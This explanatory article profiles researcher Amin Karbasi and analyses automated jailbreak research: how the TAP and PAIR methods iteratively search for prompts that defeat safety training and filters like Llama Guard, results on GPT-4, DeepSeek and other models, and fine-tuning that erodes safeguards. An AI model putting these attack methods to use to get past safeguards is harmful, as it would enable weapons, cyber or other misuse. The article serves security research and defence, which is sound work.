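# Amin Karbasi on automated jailbreaking and the robustness of language models

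## Karbasi's career, Robust Intelligence and the basic terms

Amin Karbasi is a machine learning researcher who leads Foundation AI, a group at the networking company Cisco that builds language models for computer security. He was previously a professor at Yale, working mostly on the theory of optimisation and learning. He also co-wrote *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method that uses one language model to find prompts that defeat another's safety training.

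A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests. Mehrotra and colleagues write that most earlier ways of getting past the refusals took either a lot of human effort or access to the model's internals. TAP needs neither. A criminal who knows nothing about language models can use an automated attack, and so can a company that wants to find the holes in its own product first. Robust Intelligence, the start-up where Karbasi became chief scientist, sold this kind of testing to companies as a service, and Cisco later bought it.

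Little of this record is Karbasi's alone. The research papers have several authors, and the claims about products come from the companies that employed him.

### The basic terms

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse anything, so developers train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate the model's replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind of reply they rated well. Developers also write a system prompt (standing instructions that guide the model's replies), and some add software that blocks undesired output.

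A guardrail is a safeguard against harmful output. Writers apply the word both to safety training and to separate filters. A guardrail trained into a model sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and later training can weaken it. A separate filter reads the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and intervenes when it detects something forbidden. Llama Guard, for example, classifies each reply and replaces undesirable ones with a refusal. In Robust Intelligence's announcement of TAP, *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023), "guardrails" chiefly meant the protections that model developers supply. In the TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues use the word for add-on filters such as Llama Guard. A headline about TAP beating guardrails could therefore refer to either.

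Filters have weaknesses of their own. According to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, researchers at Robust Intelligence found flaws in guardrail software from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023, and in one scenario they got language models to release personal information from a supposedly secure database. (The article's author had worked at Robust Intelligence, as she discloses.)

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a harmful request that its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two general reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's aim of being useful against its aim of being safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. For example, a model may be able to read a request in an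 unusual encoding even though its safety training dealt only with plain language. They used these ideas to design new attacks, tried both new and known attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and found that the models still had weaknesses despite extensive testing before release. Those models are now several generations old, but neither explanation depends on a particular model.

Black-box access means being able to send a model prompts and read its replies without seeing its internal parameters. Any customer of a commercial chatbot has it. White-box attacks use the parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to complying, so they work directly only on models whose parameters the attacker can see. Many also produce meaningless strings that a filter can easily spot. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that a successful black-box attack shows that keeping a model's internals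 secret, a common industry practice, does not prevent attacks.

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. People can do this by hand or automate it with software, and the security industry calls the automated form algorithmic red teaming. In a set-up like TAP's, the target is the model under test, the attacker model writes candidate prompts, and the evaluator model scores prompts and replies.

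Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they found a working jailbreak. If they find jailbreaks for 80 out of 100 harmful requests, the rate is 80%, whether each one took a single try or fifty. Because the rate doesn't reflect the number of tries, Mehrotra and colleagues also report how many queries they sent to the target. The rate depends on which requests the tester chose and who judged the replies, so figures from different tests are seldom directly comparable. It also doesn't measure how likely an ordinary user is to come across harmful output, since the tester is trying to get it.

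### Academic and industrial posts

Karbasi took his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where Rüdiger Urbanke and Martin Vetterli were his advisors. He defended his thesis, *Graph-Based Information Processing* (2012), on 19 October of that year. The thesis covers subjects including sensor networks, group testing, active learning and the navigation of social networks, and it won EPFL's Patrick Denantes Memorial Prize.

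The next two years are less well documented. ScholarLink's *Dr. Amin Karbasi*, a third-party profile, lists him at ETH Zurich as a postdoctoral researcher from 2013 to 2014 and at Yale from 2014. His own website, *Amin Karbasi*, mentions an ETH research fellowship, which is consistent with the profile, but gives no dates for it or for his time at Yale.

At Yale he became associate professor of electrical engineering, computer science, and statistics and data science. He also worked at Google, and for a time he held both posts. The Vector Institute's *Amin Karbasi*, a speaker listing for a 2024 event, describes him as a Yale associate professor and a staff scientist at Google in New York. The TAP paper lists the same two affiliations for him. Five of its seven authors gave Robust Intelligence as an affiliation, but Karbasi did not.

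He then became chief scientist of Robust Intelligence. Neither he nor Cisco gives a starting date. The revised TAP paper keeps the Yale and Google affiliations, even though it includes results on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That suggests he started late, perhaps only months before Cisco bought the company, although authors often keep the affiliations they had when they did the work.

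Karbasi's author page on Cisco's blog lists him as vice president and chief AI scientist, head of Foundation AI and an adjunct professor at Stanford. It lists Yale and Google as past roles, so profiles that still show him at Yale, such as ScholarLink's, are out of date. Stanford's page on him places the adjunct post in the department of Management Science and Engineering but gives an older Cisco title, senior director. Cisco also names him as a scientific adviser to Berkeley's Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science.

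### Theoretical research

ML Anthology's *Karbasi, Amin*, an index of machine learning papers, has 109 entries under his name, and submodular functions are the commonest subject among them. A submodular function assigns a value to every subset of some collection, in such a way that a new item adds less the more one already has. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any item e outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

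Coverage is the standard example. Suppose camera 1 covers the hall and the kitchen, camera 2 the kitchen and the study, and camera 3 the study and the garage. Let f count the rooms covered. Adding camera 3 to camera 1 alone gains two rooms. Adding it to cameras 1 and 2 gains only the garage, because camera 2 already covers the study. *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2016), by Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi, Sarkar and Krause, is an example of this line of work. An earlier conference paper with the same main title describes the task as finding representative elements in massive data.

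In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. It must therefore balance trying options to learn about them against choosing the one with the best rewards so far. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2021), by Esfandiari, Karbasi, Mehrabian and Mirrokni, is about the version where choices come in batches.

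A learning algorithm is replicable if two runs on fresh samples from the same source, with the same internal random choices, give the same output with high probability. *Replicable Bandits* (2023), by Esfandiari, Kalavasis, Karbasi and three co-authors, applies this definition to bandit problems.

The index also lists security papers that predate the jailbreak work, one on adversarially robust models in 2020 and others on data poisoning (the corruption of training data by an attacker) in 2021 and 2022.

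### Robust Intelligence

Yaron Singer, then a professor of computer science and applied mathematics at Harvard, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, who had taken his graduate seminar as an undergraduate. In *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, Warner traces the idea to a problem Singer encountered as a doctoral student. In his example, a route planner first predicts travel times and then computes the fastest route as if the predictions were facts, so any error in the predictions carries over into the route.

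The company's early product was for models that make predictions rather than models that generate text. Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* describes an "AI Firewall" that learned from a particular model's weaknesses and wrapped around the model to keep it from making mistakes. The travel company Expedia became the first customer in September 2020, when the product, according to Warner, was still a mock-up. In January 2023 a large prospective client began to doubt that the company's work was relevant to language models, and other customers paused their spending. Oshiba led a team of two engineers that had six weeks to produce a firewall prototype for generative AI. Through early work with a paying customer, the company then learned that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on data for a particular task or field, was exposing models to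 new security risks.

By the time of its sale the company offered two products, which Robust Intelligence marketed as usable separately but better together. AI Validation was the automated testing. When a developer registered a new model, the software could start an assessment by itself. It sent the model thousands of inputs and analysed the replies for failures in more than 150 categories, according to Robust Intelligence's *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation*. The company sorted these under four heads:

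| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Abuse | hate speech, malicious code, disinformation |
| Privacy | leaks of personal data or of information about the model |
| Integrity | off-topic answers and hallucination (false statements that a model produces as if they were true) |
| Availability | denial of service, increased computing cost |

The software then recommended guardrails for the weaknesses it had found, and the second product, AI Protection, enforced them. AI Protection was the later form of the AI Firewall, a separate filter that checked incoming prompts and outgoing replies. Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* lists TAP among the techniques that generated examples of failures, which the company used to update the firewall's detections.

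The company thus had a commercial interest in what the TAP research found. Its December 2023 announcement, which does not name Karbasi, called the guardrails supplied by model developers too weak to protect businesses and ended by inviting readers to ask about the AI Firewall. An outside expert, the computer security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University, likewise took TAP as evidence that human fine-tuning is not watertight protection, according to AIPressRoom's *A New Trick Uses AI to Jailbreak AI Models*, a repost of a WIRED article. He advised companies to add safeguards and to design their systems so that a jailbreak would not give malicious users access to things they shouldn't have. His advice supports the general case for extra protection, but it is not evidence for the company's claim that its own firewall had the broadest coverage and greatest performance on the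 market. The product page gives no comparative figures for that claim.

Karbasi does not appear to have been a founder of Robust Intelligence. The company lists only Singer and Oshiba as founders on its own page, and Harvard Magazine names the same two. Cisco and Karbasi both give his role as chief scientist, without describing what the job involved.

Cisco announced on 26 August 2024 that it intended to buy the start-up, in which it had already invested. It completed the purchase on 24 September, according to an update to its *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024), though Cisco elsewhere dates the acquisition to October. The companies did not disclose the price at the time, as SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* reported, but Warner's profile for Sequoia, the start-up's first investor, gives it as $400 million. Cisco wanted to build the start-up's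 testing and filtering technology into the network and security products that its customers' AI traffic already passes through. The start-up became the basis of Cisco AI Defense, a commercial security product, and of Foundation AI, a group that Cisco launched on 28 April 2025 and Karbasi now leads (Cisco, 2025).

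## How Tree of Attacks with Pruning works and what it showed

TAP builds on an earlier black-box attack called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues published in October 2023. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and an evaluator model scores the reply. The attacker then uses the reply and the score to revise the prompt. TAP keeps this loop, but its attacker works on several versions of a prompt at once, and its evaluator discards unpromising ones before they reach the target.

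### The search

Mehrotra and colleagues set the task out as an optimisation problem. Given a harmful request G, the aim is to find the prompt P that maximises

E[Judge(G, R)],

where R is the target's reply to P, and Judge is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a reply that fully answers G. The formula uses an expected value because a model can reply differently to the same prompt. P must be meaningful text, and it must be on topic, meaning that it still asks for what G asks for. Otherwise the attacker could get a friendly reply simply by asking for something harmless.

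In the experiments GPT-4 played the part of Judge, and it also decided whether prompts were on topic. The attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model with little safety training, because a well-trained model would probably refuse to write such prompts. Starting from the plain harmful request, TAP repeats four steps:

1. **Branch.** For each prompt still in play, the attacker notes how to improve it and writes a new version. It does this several times over, so each prompt gets several successors.
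2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** The evaluator discards every new prompt that no longer asks for the same information as the original request.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. **Keep the best.** If no reply scored 10, TAP keeps the prompts with the highest scores for the next round and deletes the rest.

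Three numbers fix the size of the search. The branching factor b is how many new versions the attacker writes of each prompt, the width w is how many prompts can survive a round, and the depth d is the maximum number of rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The first round then produces at most 4 prompts and the second at most 16, of which 10 survive. Each of the remaining eight rounds produces at most 40. The most queries the target could receive is therefore

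4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

The paper also gives a looser limit, b × w × d = 400. Against GPT-4, TAP sent an average of 28.8 queries per request, including requests where it failed. It stops at the first success, and the evaluator discarded about half of the new prompts as off-topic. Even on Llama-2-7B, where nearly every search ran to the end, the average was 66.4.

With b = 1 and no off-topic pruning, TAP becomes PAIR. The PAIR paper found that long conversations with one attacker did not help much, so it recommended many short ones, with three rounds each and up to 60 queries in total. Mehrotra and colleagues saw two problems with this. Every conversation started from the same place, so the attacker kept producing nearly the same first prompt. Most of its prompts were also off-topic, and after one off-topic prompt, the next was more likely to be off-topic too. Branching reduces the repetition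 because each branch has its own history of attempts, and pruning removes off-topic prompts before they affect later ones.

The query counts leave out calls to the attacker and evaluator models. Mehrotra and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a real attacker wants to avoid detection and save on the target's fees. With GPT-4 as evaluator, the whole procedure cost less than $3 per harmful request for any of the commercial models.

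### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The main test used 50 harmful requests in 32 categories, selected for the PAIR paper from a larger collection called AdvBench. On GPT-4, TAP found jailbreaks for 90% of them, against 60% for PAIR, and needed fewer queries on average (28.8 against 39.6). The gap was wider on GPT-4 Turbo, at 84% against 44%. In tests on newer models added in the revised paper, TAP reached 94% on GPT-4o, where PAIR reached 78%, and 60% on Claude 3 Opus. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't show how well TAP would work on current ones.

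Llama-2-7B was the exception, with TAP succeeding on only two of 50 requests, or 4%. When Mehrotra and colleagues tried their own prompts on it, it refused every request for harmful information, even when that meant ignoring other instructions. It was more vulnerable to GCG, a white-box attack that searches for effective strings of characters, which had a 54% success rate but needed about 256,000 queries.

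After finishing the other experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues built a second set of 123 requests to check that the results did not depend on the original 50. A language model wrote the new requests from AdvBench examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. TAP's success rates hardly changed on GPT-4 (89%) and GPT-4 Turbo (85%), and PAIR reached 60% and 52%. However, the second set was not very independent, because the new requests resemble the old ones.

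The revised paper also reports tests on targets protected by the Llama Guard filter, which TAP still bypassed. The evaluator gives a blocked reply a low score and the attacker changes its approach, just as it would after a refusal from the target. Llama Guard is a small model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, so the result is weak evidence of how TAP would perform against the classifier systems that developers built later.

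To find out which parts of TAP mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, 40 repeats | 48% | 33.1 |

Without pruning, the method sent more prompts but succeeded less often, because it keeps only ten prompts each round and off-topic prompts took up some of those places. Branching mattered more for success than pruning, which mainly reduced the number of queries. The version without branching still pruned and had 40 attempts at each request, yet it did only slightly better than PAIR's 44%.

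The wording of the attacker's instructions mattered much less. With simpler instructions without the worked examples, TAP still succeeded on 82% of the requests, though it needed 35 queries on average.

Some of the prompts also worked on models they had not been written for. Of those that jailbroke GPT-4, 64% also worked on GPT-4 Turbo and 56% on GPT-3.5, but 27% worked on Google's PaLM-2 and none on Llama-2-7B. These figures reflect a lenient standard, because the researchers asked GPT-4 to assess each case ten times and counted a single "yes" as success.

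### How far the success rates can be trusted

Tree of Attacks with Pruning used GPT-4 both to guide the search and to judge whether it had succeeded, so any reply that GPT-4 mistook for a jailbreak counted as one. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 wrongly passed 13% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed none that were.

A 13% error rate sounds modest, but TAP gives the evaluator many chances to make the error. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every harmless reply, the chance of at least one in n replies would be

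1 − 0.87ⁿ,

which is about 50% for five replies and 94% for twenty. The true situation cannot have been that bad. On Llama-2-7B, TAP sent an average of 66 queries per request, and at that rate almost every search would have ended in a false alarm. The evaluator reported success on only 4%. Plain refusals evidently seldom fooled it, and the mistakes presumably fell mostly on replies that played along with the prompt without giving away anything harmful. That makes the problem worse for models that tend to play along, and no single correction fits all the targets.

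Evaluator errors could also lower the success rate, because a false positive ends the search and TAP may have stopped shortly before finding a real jailbreak. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, it repeatedly labeled attempts as successful when GPT-4 did not, and the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. With Llama Guard as the evaluator, the rate was 26%.

An appendix gives rates based on the researchers' own reading of the replies. They did this without knowing which method had produced each reply, which matters because one of the methods was their own.

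| Target | TAP, scored by GPT-4 | TAP, scored by people | PAIR, scored by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 22% |

TAP's rate on GPT-4 drops from 90% to 74%, and its lead over PAIR shrinks from 30 points to 14. That 14-point lead is seven of the 50 requests, which could be chance if it were the only result. But TAP did better on every target, so the conclusion that it beat PAIR looks safe, though the size of its advantage is much less certain.

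People counted more jailbreaks than the GPT-4 evaluator did on GPT-3.5, and also with PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, where people counted 58% and the evaluator 44%. An evaluator that never missed a jailbreak could not have counted fewer than people did on the same replies, so the 0% false-negative rate cannot hold throughout.

The researchers cut off the target's replies at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Whoever does the scoring, a successful jailbreak therefore shows only that the model began to answer when it should have refused, not that the whole answer would have been correct or useful to a criminal.

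Mehrotra and colleagues still published the method and an implementation. They argue that developers can use the prompts it finds for further safety training, and that open research draws attention and money to the problem. They had informed the organisations affected and released only a handful of working prompts. They also argue that using the code takes some technical knowledge, but their introduction calls automated attacks dangerous because people who know nothing about language models can use them. The other reasons make a better case for publishing, especially since PAIR was already public.

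### The three claims of December 2023

Robust Intelligence drew broader conclusions when it announced TAP on 5 December 2023. It suggested that the weakness was universal across language models, said it saw no obvious patch that would fundamentally fix it, and listed as a finding that more capable models are easier to break. The first two claims are the company's, but the third also appeared in the first version of the paper, so Karbasi shares responsibility for it with his co-authors.

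Karbasi's own view of the three is not on record. He discussed TAP with Yaron Singer, then chief executive of Robust Intelligence, in the first interview of the company's *AI Security Interview Series*. The company's page for the interview introduces Karbasi as a Yale professor and has a few lines of description, but no transcript or quotations from either man. By the time the paper came out at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, Mehrotra and colleagues listed him under Robust Intelligence at Cisco.

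The claim that more capable models are easier to break had little support even in 2023. Mehrotra and colleagues based it on the finding that TAP easily broke the GPT models and PaLM-2 but not Llama-2-7B. However, TAP also broke Vicuna-13B, a modest open model, on 98% of the requests. The pattern therefore depended on Llama-2-7B alone, and the researchers themselves attributed that model's resistance to its tendency to refuse. The revised results weakened the claim further. TAP broke Claude 3 Opus on 60% of the requests and GPT-3.5, a far less capable model, on 76%. When people did the scoring, the rates were 42% and 80%, and GPT-3.5 was also easier to break than GPT-4.

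A much larger test has since suggested the opposite. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran TAP, PAIR and two similar attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Paul Kassianik also co-wrote the TAP paper and works in Karbasi's group at Cisco. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models, including Llama-2-7B, the model behind the 2023 claim, did not fit the trend because they were unusually hard to break.

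A model's protection may come from its safeguards rather than its capability, however. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and that the improvements came from engineering work on safeguards. His study measured something different from that of Panfilov and colleagues, who used automated attackers and gave every target the same protective system prompt. Davies drew on his team's attacks on frontier systems, whose developers had invested very unequally in safeguards. Neither study supports the claim that capability makes a model easier to break.

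In the paper, TAP succeeded on two of 50 requests with Llama-2-7B, so the company's own research contradicted any claim that TAP works on every model. The announcement, released the same day, named Llama-2 alongside GPT-4 as a model that TAP could induce to produce hundreds of harmful responses within minutes.

TAP also had low success rates on some later models. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Karbasi co-wrote, reported rates of 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20% on OpenAI's o1-preview and 0% on Cygnet, a model with a strict safety filter. The paper's own method guided the search with more detailed feedback than success or failure. It did better than TAP on several of these models but rarely succeeded on Cygnet.

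The claim is much better supported if it means that every model can be broken somehow. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. Its testers look for what Davies calls universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across the many exchanges a harmful project would need. Finding one is harder than TAP's task of finding a prompt that works for a single request.

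But for certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one. Protection also varied within a single system, where biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock and other harmful content about 10 minutes. Models with openly published parameters were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

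There is no obvious patch. Mehrotra and colleagues suggested a filter that checks replies and blocks harmful ones, but they doubted it would suit chatbots that show their answers word by word, since part of a harmful answer would appear before the filter had read all of it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later built filters for that situation, using a method it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The 2025 paper of the same name describes two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. The developers train both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so they can produce new training data when a new threat comes up.

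The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is mainly about reducing the compute such filters need. A check that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. This second classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an attacker can disguise an answer to look harmless by itself. The developers, who are assessing their own product, report strong protection against universal jailbreaks with few mistaken refusals. The low number of mistaken refusals matters because a filter that blocked every sensitive question would be easy to build but useless. Outside testers have started to measure both protection and mistaken refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques,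 and on still answering harmless ones.

None of this is a fundamental fix, so the company's second claim still holds in that narrow sense. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's developers propose using automated red teaming to produce better training data, which means they expect to keep finding vulnerabilities.

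*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test, published in July, of how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers could not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Along with the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, based entirely on defences that some developers already used.

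## Tests of DeepSeek R1 and fine-tuned models, and the case for routine testing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, reportedly at a small fraction of the usual training cost. By the end of the month, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, had attacked it with an automated jailbreaking program. Cisco, Karbasi's employer, published the result and names six of the researchers, including Karbasi, Yaron Singer and Paul Kassianik. It was published on Friday 31 January, going by *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025).

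### The DeepSeek R1 test

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each one, the program searched for a jailbreak. To make the results repeatable, they ran the target models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. They used software to detect refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50. Cisco did not name the program but described its success on a reasoning model as an advance on TAP.

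R1 complied with all 50 requests. Cisco published the other models' results in a chart, which the press reported inconsistently. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* gives attack success rates of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The 86% evidently belongs to OpenAI's GPT-4o, since a reader who commented under Cisco's article gave it as ChatGPT's rate. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* adds 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* places the sixth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, between 36% and 96%.

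Fifty requests can settle some of these comparisons but not others. If a model's true rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attempts is p⁵⁰, which drops below 2.5% once p is under about 0.929. The usual 95% interval for R1 therefore starts near 93%. The same method gives these intervals for the other models:

| Model | Requests jailbroken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
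| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 15–40% |

R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not clearly easier than Llama. The program failed only twice in 100 attempts on R1 and Llama, both times on Llama. If the two models were equally weak, the chance of that would be (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about one in four. The program failed on seven requests to GPT-4o, and the same calculation gives less than 1%, so R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o. Cisco's statement that R1 "contrasts starkly" with other leading models therefore fits only some of them.

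The intervals allow only for the luck of the draw from HarmBench. A different attack or a stricter judge could have moved every figure.

### Why the test cannot explain the weakness

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the model checking its own intermediate steps) and distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one).

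To test this, the researchers would have needed two models that differed only in how DeepSeek trained them. Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China* points out that R1 is a refined version of DeepSeek-V3. That made V3 the closest comparison available, but it was not among the six models tested. If V3 was already just as easy to jailbreak, the reasoning training did not make R1 more vulnerable.

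The results don't fit the suggestion well either. The most resistant model, o1-preview, was also a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 405B, which was not, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause. Cisco itself describes it as a way of producing smaller models from the large one, so it can't have weakened the large one.

DeepSeek may have put little work into safety. DJ Sampath, a Cisco executive, told WIRED that the investment had perhaps not gone into safety and security, and TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* repeated the remark. This claim, which is Sampath's and not Karbasi's, differs from the one in the article, because a developer could use the same cheap methods and spend more on safeguards.

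### DeepSeek's later models

R1-0528, an update to R1, did little better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found that it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models on its own machines rather than through the developers' services, but that cannot be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose parameters are secret. The comparison may therefore have tested DeepSeek's models without any filter and some US models with one.

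In 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) rated about level with GPT-5 in capability. CAISI's evaluation did not cover jailbreaks, but FAR.AI's did. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they put to it directly, so a buyer who had tried only direct requests would have thought it safe. They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. One was a public jailbreak written for an earlier model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

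DeepSeek commissioned a test of the August version from Concordia AI, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results. Seven of the 36 evaluations dealt with resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Concordia found the model substantially safer than the April version, but jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails outside the model improved its robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. Users who download and run the model themselves don't get these guardrails unless they add them.

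These results suggest that DeepSeek now trains its models to refuse, but that the training gives way easily under attack.

### The fine-tuning study

A company can also start with a well-protected model and accidentally weaken it. Robust Intelligence reported a case of this in May 2024, eight months before the R1 test. The study is the company's research, and there is no sign that Karbasi took part. The press release (Robust Intelligence, 2024) quotes only Singer, and the version on Cisco's blog lists Blaine Nelson, an engineering architect, as its author.

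The team chose Llama-2-7B, which had largely resisted TAP, for its strong safeguards. They compared it with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further on texts from biomedicine, finance and law. The jailbreak prompts came from the dataset behind *Jailbroken*, the 2023 paper on why safety training fails. The team dropped harmless requests and prompts in encodings that such small models could not read, which left 250 prompts. People scored every reply from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness.

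Of the original model's replies, 1.6% scored above 1 for harmfulness, compared with 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6% for the three fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned versions were slightly worse at comprehending the prompts, so better comprehension does not explain the difference.

Both publications state that the fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely" to produce a harmful response. This confuses odds with probability. Out of 250 replies, the original gave 4 harmful ones and the fine-tuned versions gave 66, 67 and 69. The odds are the number of harmful replies divided by the number of harmless ones, so for the lowest of the three the odds ratio is

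(66/184) ÷ (4/246) ≈ 22.1,

and for the highest it is about 23.4. The probability rose much less, by a factor of 66/4 = 16.5 at the low end and 69/4 ≈ 17.3 at the high end. "About 17 times more likely" would have been right. Elsewhere in its article Cisco does correctly write "22 times greater odds".

Even the factor of 17 is unreliable, because it depends on only four harmful replies from the original model. If there had been six, the factor would have been about 11. But the rise from under 2% to over 26% is too large to be chance, and is a better figure to quote than either ratio.

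Nelson's explanation, which he presents as a hypothesis, is that safety training lowers the probability of word sequences that lead to harmful text but does not remove the model's ability to produce it. Fine-tuning then changes the model's parameters to favour new material, and nothing guarantees that those probabilities stay low.

Other researchers agree that harmless data can do damage, but they differ on how much. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an earlier paper by Qi and colleagues, had already found that harmless data weakens safety training, though less than harmful data does. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, measured a much smaller effect on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B:

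| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| General harmless instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful material (two datasets) | 42.5% and 61.7% |

Their success rates differ by multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which implies about 80 test requests per attack. If so, fine-tuning on a harmless or specialist dataset never gave any attack more than four extra successes, which could easily be chance. The amount of training may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Pandey and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, stopped early, and had only about 500 to 1,100 examples in each specialist field, while the Microsoft researchers had continued training on large bodies of specialist text. Robust Intelligence also tested only one original model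 and one fine-tuning method, which is weak support for its statement that the problem is "broadly applicable".

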